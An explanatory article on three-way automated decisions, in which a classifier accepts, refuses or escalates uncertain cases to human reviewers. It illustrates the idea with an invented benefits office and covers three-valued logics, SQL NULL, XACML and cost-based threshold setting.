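# Three-valued decisions: sending uncertain automated outcomes to human review

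## What a three-way automated decision is

A three-way automated decision is one in which a computer system can return "true", "false" or "indeterminate", which commits it to neither. The organisation that runs the system acts directly on the first two answers and gives every indeterminate case to a person, who decides it. *Learning with Rejection* mentions two versions, a diagnostic system that orders more tests and a telephone system that connects the caller to a customer representative when it cannot interpret what the caller says.

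A three-way decision addresses a known weakness of machine-learning models. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) points out that a standard model returns a prediction for every input, including the inputs on which it is likely to be wrong. Sending those inputs to people should make the remaining predictions more accurate, while people still handle only a small part of the work. Whether this works depends on some arithmetic and on how good the reviewers are.

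### From a case to a score to a decision

A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 applications a day and must decide whether the proposition "this applicant is eligible" is true for each one. It uses a classifier, a program its engineers have fitted to past applications with known correct outcomes. The classifier uses facts from the form, such as income, savings and household size. Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, multiplies each fact by a weight learned from the past cases, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. A neural network goes through many more steps but can produce the same sort of number.

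That number is the score. A high score means that the application looks like past applications from eligible people. If the scores are also well calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, about 90 of every 100 applicants with a score of 0.9 are eligible.

The usual way to turn a score into a decision is to pick a single threshold, say 0.5, then pay every applicant at or above it and refuse everyone below. Applicants who score 0.51 and 0.99 are then both paid, though the first case is close to a coin toss. An applicant who scores 0.49 is refused on practically the same evidence as the one who scores 0.51.

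Adding a second threshold to a yes/no system creates a range of scores that get neither answer. Under the rule in *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), a score at or above the upper threshold gives a positive answer, a score at or below the lower threshold gives a negative one, and a score strictly between them gives a third output, PASS, which hands the case to another decision-maker. Engineers can fit the two thresholds to an existing classifier after training, so an office that already has a yes/no system does not need to build a new one.

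In the invented office, the system accepts applicants who score at or above the upper threshold of 0.96 and refuses those who score at or below the lower threshold of 0.10. The 12% in between, 1,200 applications a day, count as indeterminate, and the system escalates them to staff for decision. A forced yes or no is the special case in which the two thresholds meet, leaving no indeterminate band between them.

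Fixed cut-offs can work well. In *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, Garris and Wilson (1992) tested one at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on a machine that read hand-printed characters. Its classifier could read about 96% of digits correctly, at some 10,100 characters a second, and a separate module tagged doubtful readings for a human transcriber. One version of that module compared the classifier's strongest output with a fixed threshold, and the other was a second neural network trained to assess the first one's outputs. Garris and Wilson expected the network to do better, but their test results did not show that it did.

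### Two kinds of error and five rates

The office can pay someone who is not eligible (a false positive) or refuse someone who is (a false negative). Both the machine and staff can make either mistake. The two mistakes seldom do equal harm, and the thresholds should depend on the harm each does and the cost of review, which is why 0.96 and 0.10 are not equally far from 0.5.

Tracking the mistakes takes five rates, and it matters which cases each one covers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the machine gets 2% of its own decisions wrong and staff get 10% of theirs wrong.

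| Term | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of all cases that the machine decides | 8,800 of 10,000, or 88% |
| Escalation rate | Share of all cases that go to a person | 1,200 of 10,000, or 12% |
| Automated error | Share of the machine's decisions that are wrong | 176 of 8,800, or 2% |
| Reviewer error | Share of escalated cases that the person decides wrongly | 120 of 1,200, or 10% |
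| System error | Share of all cases that end in a wrong decision, by machine or person | 296 of 10,000, or 2.96% |

Coverage and the escalation rate always add up to one. The other three rates fit together like this:

system error = (coverage × automated error) + (escalation rate × reviewer error)

With the numbers above, that is 0.88 × 0.02 + 0.12 × 0.10 = 0.0296.

Automated error is the figure a supplier would most like to quote, but it is not very informative on its own. An office could bring it close to zero by letting the machine decide only the ten most obvious applications each day and leaving the other 9,990 to staff. Hendrickx and colleagues call this the trade-off between coverage and performance. They consider both extremes useless in practice, whether a model nearly always answers and is often wrong or is nearly always right because it hardly ever answers. System error is harder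 to make look good because it covers every application, whether the machine or staff decided it, but it leaves out the staff's time.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a third answer predates the computer. In 1920 the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz proposed a third truth value for statements about a future that is not yet settled. His example, given in translation in the Open Logic Project's *Łukasiewicz logic*, was the statement that he would be in Warsaw at noon on 21 December of the following year. He argued that if the statement were already true, his presence would be necessary, and if it were already false, his presence would be impossible. He took it to be neither, so he gave it the value ½, "the possible". The American logician Stephen Kleene introduced a third value for partial computations, which give no answer for some inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's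 *Many-Valued Logic* dates this to 1938, and *The cylindric algebras of three-valued logic* (Feldman, 1998) explains the value as "undefined". Kleene's version is closer to the benefits office case, because an applicant with a score of 0.6 is either eligible or not, but the procedure hasn't given an answer.

Engineers working on reading machines arrived at the same idea. Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957) treated the recognition of badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. Its design had one channel for each character plus a "rejection channel" for signals that the system should not classify, and one of its criteria was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave an optimum rule for rejecting and a general relation between the two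 rates. The computer scientist Yiyu Yao introduced the name "three-way decisions" in 2009 within rough set theory, a mathematical treatment of categories that the available data cannot sharply delimit. Yao's *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)* describes one region for acceptance, one for rejection and a boundary region for abstaining or deferring, with a pair of thresholds that reflect how much error of each kind is tolerable. The newest branch, learning to defer, began with a paper that Madras and colleagues posted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Earlier training methods applied the same fixed penalty to each case the machine passed on. Madras and colleagues replaced it with the loss from the human decision on that particular case, so that training could take account of the person receiving the cases. They also proved that the old method is a special case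 of the new one, in which the human's loss is the same on every example.

### Escalating, refusing and hedging

"Reject" has two meanings in this literature. Chow uses it for leaving a character unclassified, while Yao uses "rejection" for a definite no. The benefits office must distinguish the two, because an applicant with a score of 0.07 has been refused, while an applicant with a score of 0.6 is still waiting for an answer.

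Escalating is also more than abstaining. Hendrickx and colleagues define a model with a reject option as a function that returns either a prediction or an empty symbol. This definition doesn't specify what happens to the case afterwards, so a form reader that leaves a doubtful field blank would satisfy it. Madras and colleagues observe that in real decision processes a PASS is often not the end, because somebody must eventually decide every case. Escalation sends the case to a person who can decide it, though even this does not guarantee an answer. In Garris and Wilson's scheme, the transcribers could also mark a character as illegible, because nobody can read some people's handwriting.

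An automated system escalates a case when it passes the power to decide that case to a person but keeps the power to decide others. A hedged answer does not do this. If the system gave staff a note on every application, such as "probably eligible, 0.7", and left the decision to them, staff would decide every case, so coverage would be zero however confident the scores were. Courts have considered tools of roughly this sort, and Madras and colleagues use the example of a risk score that a judge sees at a bail hearing. If the system instead paid the applicant and added to the letter that the assessment was uncertain, the system would have made the decision, and the wording would not change who was responsible for the result.

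### When the third outcome helps

When does allowing a third outcome make the whole system of machine and people work better than forcing a yes or no?

Suppose the invented office closed its review desk and used a single threshold somewhere between 0.10 and 0.96. The machine would still make 176 mistakes on the 8,800 clear applications, but it would also have to decide the 1,200 unclear ones. If it got 30% of those wrong, that would add 360 mistakes, for a total of 536 and a system error of 5.36%. With staff deciding the unclear cases, the total was 296. Review therefore prevents 240 wrong decisions a day and takes 1,200 human decisions to do it, or five reviews for each mistake avoided. Most of those reviews don't improve the outcome, because the machine would have got 840 of the 1,200 right by itself. Garris and Wilson counted this among the drawbacks of any reject mechanism. It catches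 correct readings along with incorrect ones, and the more it catches, the more typing people have to do by hand.

If staff are wrong on 35% of the escalated cases instead of 10%, they make 420 mistakes, the total rises to 596, and the office would have made fewer mistakes without them. If all errors count alike and review costs nothing, escalation helps when people make fewer mistakes than the machine *on the escalated cases*. Their error rate on all applications is the wrong figure to use, because the hard cases collect in the indeterminate band, and a caseworker who rarely errs on ordinary applications may err a good deal more often there.

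People can often find out more than the classifier can, which is a decent reason to expect them to decide better. A caseworker, for example, can telephone an employer or ask for a missing payslip. Both Madras and colleagues and *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) model this by giving the human decision-maker information that the classifier never sees. But extra information doesn't guarantee a better decision, so the machine's uncertainty alone isn't enough to settle who should decide. Madras and colleagues imagine a system for detecting melanoma that does badly on tumours without pigment and so passes them to a doctor. If the doctor does even worse on such tumours, they argue, it may be better to let the machine predict despite its uncertainty. They also argue that if a doctor is more biased against some group of patients than the machine is, the machine should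 pass on fewer of that group's cases.

Researchers have since tried to train the division of labour directly. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) used samples of an expert's decisions to train a classifier together with a "rejector" that chooses between the classifier and the expert, with the aim of beating either alone. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) showed that earlier methods can miss a good combination even when a simple one exists that makes no errors. They also proved that finding a low-error pair of linear functions is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem of this kind.

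Another difficulty is that Madras and colleagues model the human decision-maker as a fixed function, so the same case with the same information gets the same treatment however many other cases arrive that day. Their experiments used partly synthetic data and simulated decision-makers because real records of human decisions were hard to obtain. The assumption of a fixed decision-maker matters for the benefits office because the calculation above used a constant 10% reviewer error. Each time the office moves a threshold, it changes how many cases its staff receive, and which ones. If staff who are wrong on 10% of 1,200 cases would be wrong on 20% of 3,000, then widening the band raises the error rate that was used to justify widening it.

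## The third value in logic and how it combines with true and false

Eligibility for a benefit seldom depends on one fact. The invented benefits office might have to establish that an applicant is a resident, has a low enough income and has savings under a limit, and any of these checks can come back indeterminate. The office then needs a rule for combining the answers into one. Its choice of rule changes how many applications go to staff, even if the checks stay the same.

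### Strong tables, weak tables and a different "if"

Logicians set out the rules for combining truth values in truth tables. Kleene's "strong" tables treat false as 0, indeterminate as ½ and true as 1. "And" takes the lower of its two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" subtracts the value from 1, so the negation of an indeterminate statement is also indeterminate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these definitions are the same as in ordinary two-valued logic, except that they allow one more value. In the weak tables, one indeterminate part makes the whole statement indeterminate.

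| A | B | A and B, strong | A and B, weak | A or B, strong | A or B, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | true |
| true | indeterminate | indeterminate | indeterminate | **true** | **indeterminate** |
| true | false | false | false | true | true |
| indeterminate | true | indeterminate | indeterminate | **true** | **indeterminate** |
| indeterminate | indeterminate | indeterminate | indeterminate | indeterminate | indeterminate |
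| indeterminate | false | **false** | **indeterminate** | indeterminate | indeterminate |
| false | true | false | false | true | true |
| false | indeterminate | **false** | **indeterminate** | indeterminate | indeterminate |
| false | false | false | false | false | false |

The two sets differ only in the entries in bold, because their inventors took the third value to mean different things. Kleene was thinking of computations that might never return an answer. If one half of an "and" is already false, the whole is false whether or not the other half ever finishes. The Russian logician Dmitry Bochvar (in 1938) and the Swedish philosopher Sören Halldén (in 1949) were concerned with paradoxes such as "this sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Halldén called his system "the Logic of Nonsense". If the third value means "meaningless", the weak tables are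 reasonable, because joining a meaningless sentence to a false one produces another meaningless sentence.

The office could use both sets of tables. The strong tables suit a missing payslip, which is like Kleene's unfinished computation. But if the income check failed because a scanner mixed up pages from two people's files, a "false" from the savings check on the same file is also unreliable, and it would be sensible to treat the whole application as indeterminate.

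Łukasiewicz, whose third value stood for a future not yet settled, used the same "and", "or" and "not" as Kleene. His conditional was different:

| If A then B (Łukasiewicz) | B false | B indeterminate | B true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false | true | true | true |
| A indeterminate | indeterminate | **true** | true |
| A true | false | indeterminate | true |

Kleene's logic reads "if A then B" as "not A, or B". Its table for "if" matches Łukasiewicz's except when A and B are both indeterminate, where Kleene's gives "indeterminate" and Łukasiewicz's gives "true". Suppose it is indeterminate whether a woman will move abroad in March. The sentence "if she moves abroad in March, she moves abroad in March" is then true in Łukasiewicz's logic, as it surely should be, but indeterminate in Kleene's. Any other sentence built with "and", "or" and "not" from indeterminate parts alone is also indeterminate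 in Kleene's logic.

Łukasiewicz's entry applies to any two unsettled statements, related or not, so "If she moves abroad in March, her rent will fall in June" also comes out true. That's a problem for a system that acts on "true" without human review, so an office that writes its rules with "if" should prefer Kleene's version.

### Five checks that must all pass

Suppose an applicant must pass five independent checks, and each returns true 90% of the time, false 6% and indeterminate 4%. All five return true in 59.0% of cases (0.90⁵), whichever truth tables the office uses.

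Under the weak tables, an application is indeterminate if at least one check is. The chance of that is 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18.5%. Under the strong tables, an application is indeterminate only if no check is false and at least one is indeterminate. The chance of that is the chance that no check is false minus the chance that all five are true, which is 0.94⁵ − 0.90⁵, or 14.3%.

| Result for 10,000 applications | Weak tables | Strong tables |
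|---|---|---|
| True | 5,905 | 5,905 |
| False | 2,249 | 2,661 |
| Indeterminate | 1,846 | 1,434 |

Each of the 412 applications that change category has at least one failed check and at least one indeterminate check. With the weak tables, staff would, for example, ask for a missing payslip from an applicant whose savings already disqualify them.

The gap widens as rules get longer. With ten such checks, the weak tables leave 33.5% of applications indeterminate and the strong tables leave 19.0%. With twenty, the share rises to 55.8% under the weak tables but falls to 16.9% under the strong tables, because a longer list of checks is more likely to contain an outright failure.

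These figures depend on the checks being independent, which real checks often aren't. If one missing document makes three checks indeterminate at once, the indeterminate results are concentrated in fewer applications. The strong tables also depend on every "false" being correct. Under them, those 412 people are refused without anyone opening the file, so a savings check that wrongly returns "false" does more damage than it would under the weak tables, where a caseworker might notice the mistake.

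### An unknown that makes no difference

Under the strong tables, some cases still go to human review unnecessarily. Suppose the office has two rules. A resident qualifies if her income is low enough, and a non-resident qualifies if she has paid enough contributions. One applicant has a low enough income and has paid enough contributions, but the office doesn't know whether she is a resident.

Under the strong tables, ½ and 1 gives ½, so "resident and low income" and "not resident and contributions paid" are both ½. Joining them with "or" also gives ½, so the system escalates the case. A caseworker then writes to the applicant for proof of address, although the applicant qualifies whether or not she is a resident.

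Changing the entries in the table would not help, because a table determines the value of a statement only from the values of its parts. If the office doesn't know whether a person is resident or whether they are disabled, "resident or not resident" and "resident or disabled" each have two parts worth ½, so any table must give both statements the same value. If that value were "true", the office would pay people without having established either fact.

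It helps to go back to the unknown facts and try every way they could turn out. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen introduced the term "supervaluation" for this idea in 1966, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to earlier work by Mehlberg on vague terms. The system lists the unknown facts, fills them in with each combination of true and false, and evaluates the rule each time with ordinary two-valued logic. If every combination gives the same answer, the system uses that answer. If the answers differ, the case is indeterminate. For the applicant with no address, there are two possibilities, and she qualifies in both, so the office can pay her without asking.

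A rule with *n* unknown facts has 2ⁿ completions, which means 1,024 for ten unknowns and over a million for twenty. No known method is fast on every large problem of this sort, but an application with twenty missing facts probably needs a person anyway. The system can also run the strong tables first. When they return true or false, every completion would give the same answer, so only the cases that come out unknown need the longer check.

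How much work this saves depends on how the rules are written. In the example with five checks, it saves none because no fact appears twice, so the indeterminate share stays at 14.3%. It saves work when rules split applicants into groups and then treat the groups alike. Leaving out impossible completions, such as one that makes an applicant both under 18 and over 65, can settle a few more cases.

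A result from supervaluation also covers only the question the office applied it to. If residents and non-residents receive different amounts, the office knows that the applicant qualifies but not how much to pay her, so somebody still has to find out where she lives.

### A truth value or a state of knowledge?

One might object that a logic that lists "indeterminate" alongside true and false confuses facts with what somebody knows about them. The applicant either is or isn't resident, and "indeterminate" describes only the office's file. The residence example gives this objection some weight, because the tables went wrong there by treating ignorance as a third residence status.

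The Polish logician Roman Suszko made a related but more technical complaint in the 1970s, when he accused Łukasiewicz of "a magnificent conceptual deceit". He argued that many-valued logics still sort their values into two groups, those that count as true in inference and those that don't. Logicians can therefore redescribe any of these logics using only two values, but the simple truth tables then stop working, because the value of a compound statement no longer follows from the values of its parts.

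The two-valued description of Łukasiewicz's logic suggests that the office can ask two yes/no questions about each proposition: has it established that the proposition is true, and has it established that the proposition is false? The proposition gets the third value when both answers are no. To route an application, the office only has to know whether it has enough evidence to pay, enough to refuse, or not enough for either. These are all states of the office's knowledge, so they don't require a proposition to be anything other than true or false.

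I think this reply works for routing, but it means accepting that the tables are an approximation. A person can know that "A or B" is true without knowing which of the two is true, and no table can represent that.

If the checks are right, the strong tables sometimes send a person a case that needed no review, but they never produce a yes or no that the facts could overturn. The value ½ is not a probability score, since ½ "and" ½ is still ½, while the probability that two fair coins both land heads is ¼.

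### What makes a case indeterminate, and who can settle it

Missing information is the easiest cause to deal with, because a caseworker can usually ask for it. The exception is information that doesn't exist yet, such as whether an employer will renew a seasonal job in the spring. This is Łukasiewicz's kind of indeterminacy, and a caseworker can't resolve it any more than the machine can. The office has to either wait or have a rule for deciding without the answer.

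An applicant may also supply every document and still resemble nobody in the past data, perhaps because her kind of work barely existed when engineers trained the classifier. A person can often handle an unfamiliar case by asking what the rule is for, although the case may be just as unfamiliar to the staff.

More documents won't help when the rule itself is vague. For example, a rule might require applicants to make a "reasonable" effort to find work. If twenty job applications a month are reasonable, nineteen surely are too, and repeating that step often enough makes zero reasonable. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, and one way to block it is to allow a borderline range in which "reasonable" is neither clearly true nor clearly false. Under supervaluation, an applicant who qualifies on every acceptable reading of the word doesn't need review. A caseworker can decide the other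 cases, but does so by choosing a cutoff rather than discovering one. It would be fairer for whoever wrote the rule to set one cutoff than for each caseworker to set a different one.

Reasonable people can disagree even when the rule is precise. Two experienced caseworkers may read the same complete file, weigh a landlord's letter against a neighbour's statement, and reach opposite conclusions. Either can close the case, but the result then depends on who was on shift. "Reviewer error" is also hard to define for such a case, because there may be no agreed answer to compare the decision with. A second reviewer or an appeal can make the outcome less arbitrary without making it correct.

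Technical faults need hardly any judgement. If the tax authority's server doesn't respond, the system should try again, and if the fault persists, the office needs an engineer. Sending 500 of these cases to caseworkers would fill their day without giving them anything to decide.

One "indeterminate" label covers all of this, so the system should record the reason along with the result. The American philosopher Nuel Belnap separated two of the reasons in the logic itself. He imagined a computer that takes in statements from several users, who may contradict one another (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). One user enters that *p* is true and *q* is false, and another enters that *p* is false. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so the computer would have to conclude that *q* is true. Belnap's logic has four values, true, false, neither and both, and the conflict over *p*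 doesn't affect the information about *q*. In the office, staff would request documents for a "neither" result and compare the documents already there for a "both" result.

### NULL in databases

Many organisations already use three-valued logic because it is built into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. E. F. Codd, who devised the relational model on which SQL is based, added a third value in 1979 to represent missing and inapplicable information, and the 1986 SQL standard adopted the approach. SQL marks an empty field as NULL. Comparing NULL with anything, even another NULL, gives UNKNOWN, which SQL combines with true and false according to the strong Kleene tables.

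Problems arise when the database has to act on an unknown result. A query returns only the rows for which its condition is true, so it leaves out unknown rows along with false ones. A constraint on what users may enter, by contrast, rejects a row only if the condition is false, so it lets unknown rows through. If the office queried its database for everyone who is resident or not resident, the list would omit every applicant whose residence field is empty. A payment run based on that query would leave these people unpaid until somebody noticed, without refusing or escalating their cases.

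A programmer can avoid this by testing for NULL explicitly and sending those rows to staff. C. J. Date and Hugh Darwen, long-standing critics of the design, argue that NULL and three-valued logic lead databases to give wrong answers. NULL is also ambiguous. An empty "date of divorce" may mean that nobody entered the date or that the applicant has never divorced, and a caseworker has something to find out only in the first case.

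### Indeterminate in access control

XACML, a language for writing rules about who may use which records, treats the third outcome more explicitly. Version 3.0 of the standard, from the industry standards body OASIS (2013), divides the work between two components. A policy decision point evaluates the rules and returns Permit, Deny, Indeterminate or NotApplicable (no rule covers the request). A policy enforcement point guards the records and acts on the result.

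Indeterminate here mostly means missing information or a technical fault. It results from an invalid expression, an error during evaluation, or the absence of an attribute (a fact about the user or the record) that the rule's author has marked as required. If a missing attribute isn't marked as required, searching for it returns an empty collection, and testing that collection for a particular value gives false. By default, a rule can therefore treat a user whose department is unknown as someone outside the department, without returning Indeterminate.

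When a rule has several conditions, the OASIS standard combines them as in the strong Kleene tables. One false condition makes an "all of" test false, and one match makes an "any of" test true, even if other conditions are indeterminate. Rules can also conflict, so whoever writes the policy picks an algorithm to combine their results. The 2024 draft of version 4.0 describes "deny-overrides", where a single Deny decides the result, "permit-overrides", where a single Permit does, and "first-applicable", which takes the result of the first rule that applies. *Combining algorithms*, from the software company Axiomatics, gives a simplified order for deny-overrides: any Deny gives Deny, otherwise any Indeterminate gives Indeterminate, and otherwise any Permit gives Permit. If Permit is treated as true and Deny as false, this order matches the strong Kleene "and".

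That order is sometimes too cautious if taken literally. Suppose one rule permits access and another fails with an error, but the failed rule could only ever have permitted access. The result would have been Permit either way. OASIS therefore defines three kinds of Indeterminate for use during evaluation, for rules that could have returned only Deny, only Permit, or either. Tracking what a failed rule could have returned applies the reasoning of supervaluation to rules instead of facts.

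The decision point drops these distinctions before it replies, so the enforcement point receives a plain Indeterminate. Its next step depends on its type. A "deny-biased" enforcement point refuses access unless the answer is Permit, and a "permit-biased" one grants access unless the answer is Deny. OASIS leaves the behaviour of the basic type undefined. The biased types may also take other steps, such as consulting another decision point or rewording or resubmitting the request. The standard's examples do not include asking a person, but nothing rules it out.

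Policy authors can also remove the third outcome earlier. Axiomatics' *Combining algorithm* describes "deny-unless-permit" and "permit-unless-deny", which hide Indeterminate and NotApplicable so that only Permit or Deny remains. This suits a program that must either open a file or not, but it discards information that a review desk would need. A participant on the OASIS committee's mailing list raised the same problem in 2008: if an algorithm returns Deny whenever a Deny was possible, nobody can tell whether the Deny was "real or potential". A benefits office, for example, could not distinguish an applicant who failed a check from one whose check never ran.

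### Goukassian's Ternary Logic

Lev Goukassian's self-published framework, Ternary Logic, places a hold between proceeding and refusing. The basic idea is the same as in the older systems, but the third value is tied to an action. No one appears to have evaluated the framework independently, so there is no outside evidence of how many cases it would hold in practice or whether holding them would improve decisions.

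## Setting the two thresholds from the costs of error and review

The benefits office's thresholds of 0.96 and 0.10 come from three costs. Suppose that paying someone who isn't eligible costs 100, refusing someone who is eligible costs 40, and a caseworker's review costs 4. The units don't matter, because only the ratios between the costs affect the thresholds. Suppose also, for now, that caseworkers are always right and that the scores are true probabilities.

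An applicant with a score of 0.97 has a 3% chance of being ineligible. Accepting her costs 3 on average (0.03 × 100), less than the 4 that a review costs, so the system should accept her. At a score of 0.90, accepting costs 10 on average, so a review is cheaper. If *p* is the probability that the applicant is eligible, accepting and reviewing cost the same when 100 × (1 − *p*) = 4, which puts the upper threshold at 0.96. Refusing costs 40 × *p* on average, which equals 4 when *p* is 0.10, so the lower threshold is 0.10.

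Without a review desk, the office would need a single threshold, set at the score where accepting and refusing have the same expected cost, which is 100/140, or about 0.71. The system would refuse an applicant who scored 0.60, even though she is more likely to be eligible than not, because a wrong payment costs two and a half times as much as a wrong refusal.

The table below divides the office's 10,000 daily applications among seven scores. The figures are invented, but they match the earlier totals of 176 mistakes on the 8,800 applications outside the band and 360 on the 1,200 inside it if the machine decided those too.

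| Score | Applications | Cheaper automatic decision | Average cost of that decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4,000 | accept | 1.0 |
| 0.97 | 2,000 | accept | 3.0 |
| 0.90 | 400 | accept | **10.0** |
| 0.60 | 400 | refuse | **24.0** |
| 0.20 | 400 | refuse | **8.0** |
| 0.07 | 400 | refuse | 2.8 |
| 0.02 | 2,400 | refuse | 0.8 |

A review at 4 is worth buying only for the three groups in bold.

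### Chow's rule and Yao's six losses

Chow's rule is the simplest version of this calculation. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for two classes, with a cost of 1 for any mistake and *c* for any rejection. The system answers "true" if p is above 1 − c, answers "false" if p is below c, and otherwise rejects the case. With c at 0.2, the thresholds are 0.8 and 0.2. The system doesn't need to know p exactly, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer. If c is above 0.5, the rejection band disappears, because even a random guess has an expected cost of only 0.5.

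Chow's two thresholds are always equally far from 0.5, which doesn't suit an office where one kind of mistake costs more than the other. Yao's decision-theoretic rough sets allow a separate loss for each combination of action and truth. *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets* (Liu, Yao and Li, 2011) labels the actions P (accept), B (the boundary region, here a review) and N (refuse). Each loss is labelled with two letters, the first for the action and the second for the truth, which is P or N.

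| | Applicant eligible | Applicant not eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | λPP = 0 | λPN = 100 |
| Review | λBP = 4 | λBN = 4 |
| Refuse | λNP = 40 | λNN = 0 |

The upper threshold, α, is the probability at which accepting and reviewing have the same expected loss. The lower threshold, β, is the probability at which reviewing and refusing do:

α = (λPN − λBN) / [(λPN − λBN) + (λBP − λPP)]

β = (λBN − λNN) / [(λBN − λNN) + (λNP − λBP)]

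With the office's losses, α is 96/(96 + 4), or 0.96, and β is 4/(4 + 36), or 0.10. The formulas apply when the loss from a review is at least as large as the loss from a correct automatic decision and smaller than the loss from a wrong one.

An indeterminate band exists only if α is greater than β, which requires

(λPN − λBN) × (λNP − λBP) > (λBP − λPP) × (λBN − λNN)

(Liu and colleagues print the equivalent inequality in the opposite direction, but this direction follows from their own formulas.) For the office, the left side is 96 × 36 and the right side is 4 × 4, so the condition holds easily. It would fail if a review cost more than about 28.6. That is the average cost of either automatic decision at a score of 0.71. At any other score, the better automatic decision costs less, so a review too expensive to be worthwhile at 0.71 is too expensive at every score. When the band exists, the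 single threshold always lies inside it.

The width of the band can vary widely between cases that look similar. Liu and colleagues applied the formulas to eight types of oilfield, where the third option was to investigate further before drilling. Further investigation was the best choice for one type when the chance of oil was between 17% and 40%, but for another only when it was between 62% and 65%.

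### Reviewers who make mistakes

The office's thresholds of 0.96 and 0.10 are based on a perfect reviewer, but its staff were wrong on 10% of the cases they received. Suppose a caseworker is right with probability *a* on every application, regardless of its score or whether the applicant is eligible. Reviewing an eligible applicant then costs 4 + 40 × (1 − *a*), because the caseworker may wrongly refuse her. Reviewing an ineligible one costs 4 + 100 × (1 − *a*). *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) includes the cost of reviewers' mistakes in the same way. Substituting these two costs for λBP and λBN in Yao's formulas gives a new pair of thresholds for each level of accuracy.

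| Reviewer accuracy | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.96 | 1,200 |
| 95% | 0.21 | 0.94 | 800 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.91 | 800 |
| 80% | 0.46 | 0.86 | 400 |
| 57% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

So with staff who are right 90% of the time, the office should be reviewing 800 applications a day instead of 1,200.

Caseworkers should stop reviewing the 400 applications with a score of 0.20, of which 80 come from eligible people. If the machine refuses all 400, it makes 80 mistakes, which cost 3,200. Caseworkers would wrongly refuse 8 of the 80 eligible applicants and wrongly pay 32 of the 320 ineligible ones. Those 40 mistakes would cost 3,520, and the reviews would cost another 1,600. So when mistakes have different costs, a review is not justified just because caseworkers make fewer mistakes than the machine.

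A less accurate reviewer should get fewer cases. The reviewer is equally likely to err on any application, while the machine is rarely wrong on the clearer ones, so as reviewer accuracy falls, review first stops being worthwhile near the edges of the band. The lower threshold moves faster than the upper one because most applicants with low scores are ineligible, and wrongly approving one of them is the more expensive mistake.

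When reviewer accuracy falls to 57%, the two thresholds meet and no cases are sent to review. A reviewer who is right half the time regardless of the case is no better than a coin toss, and the extra seven percentage points are just enough to offset the cost of the review.

### Whether two thresholds beat one

Yao made the general claim in the title of a 2011 paper, *The superiority of three-way decisions in probabilistic rough set models*. If the losses and probabilities are right, adding a third option should do no harm, because the system picks the action with the lowest expected loss from three instead of two and can always ignore the third. But the gain is zero unless there is a band between the two thresholds and some cases fall inside it. With perfect reviewers, the office's daily cost falls from 29,840 with a single threshold to 17,840 with two, including 4,800 for reviews.

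Deng and Yao (2014) give a different reason for preferring two thresholds, which is to control the level of each kind of error. With a single threshold at 0.71, 2.2% of the office's acceptances and 11% of its refusals are wrong. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 cuts wrong refusals to 4.9% but doubles wrong acceptances to 4.4%. With thresholds of 0.96 and 0.10, 1.7% of the machine's acceptances and 2.7% of its refusals are wrong, and no single threshold could keep both rates that low.

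The cost of reaching a decision can reverse the result, though. In *Granular Computing and Sequential Three-Way Decisions*, Yao (2013) separates this cost from the cost of wrong decisions and compares the three-way method with examining every case in full detail from the start, rather than with forcing a quick yes or no. The three-way method starts with a cheap look at each case and goes into detail only when that doesn't settle it. Yao concludes that the method is a poor choice if most cases need the detailed look anyway, because those cases incur the cost of both looks. If the first look cost the benefits office 0.10 per application, escalation would save processing costs as long as fewer than 97.5% of applications went to staff. If the first look were an interview costing 3, the limit would be 25%.

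*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives a break-even review cost, below which deferring cases beats the best single threshold. In the office's case, perfect reviewers prevent mistakes worth 16,800 on 1,200 applications, so the break-even cost is 14 per review. But this is an average over the band, so the desk can save money overall even when some reviews cost more than they save. If a review cost 12, the desk would save 2,400 a day with its existing thresholds, but 4,800 if it reviewed only the applications that score 0.60.

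### Assumptions behind the formulas

The formulas need probabilities, but an engineer has only scores. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are estimated from data, as they are in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when these estimates contain errors. It proposes separate thresholds for each class, which did better in tests on remote-sensing images. If only 93% of applicants who score 0.97 are eligible, accepting one automatically costs 7 on average, so the office should have sent these applications to review at a cost of 4 each.

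The least realistic assumption is probably that caseworkers are equally accurate on every case. Suppose two applicants both score 0.60, so that refusing either one costs 24 on average. The first has a missing payslip, and caseworkers are right about such applications 98% of the time. A review costs 5.3, including the caseworkers' mistakes, which is far less than a refusal. The second is self-employed with complicated accounts, and caseworkers are right about such applications only 65% of the time. A review then costs 26.4, so automatic refusal costs slightly less. Because the two applicants have the same score, no pair of thresholds on the score can send the first to review and refuse the second automatically.

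The more general rule compares the machine with the reviewer on the particular case. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) proves that, with two classifiers, the first should hand a case to the second if the second's chance of being right is higher by more than the cost of using it. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) makes the same comparison between a model and a human expert, using expected losses. To apply either rule, the office would need to know how accurate its staff are on each type of application. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) covers experts whose accuracy may change over time.

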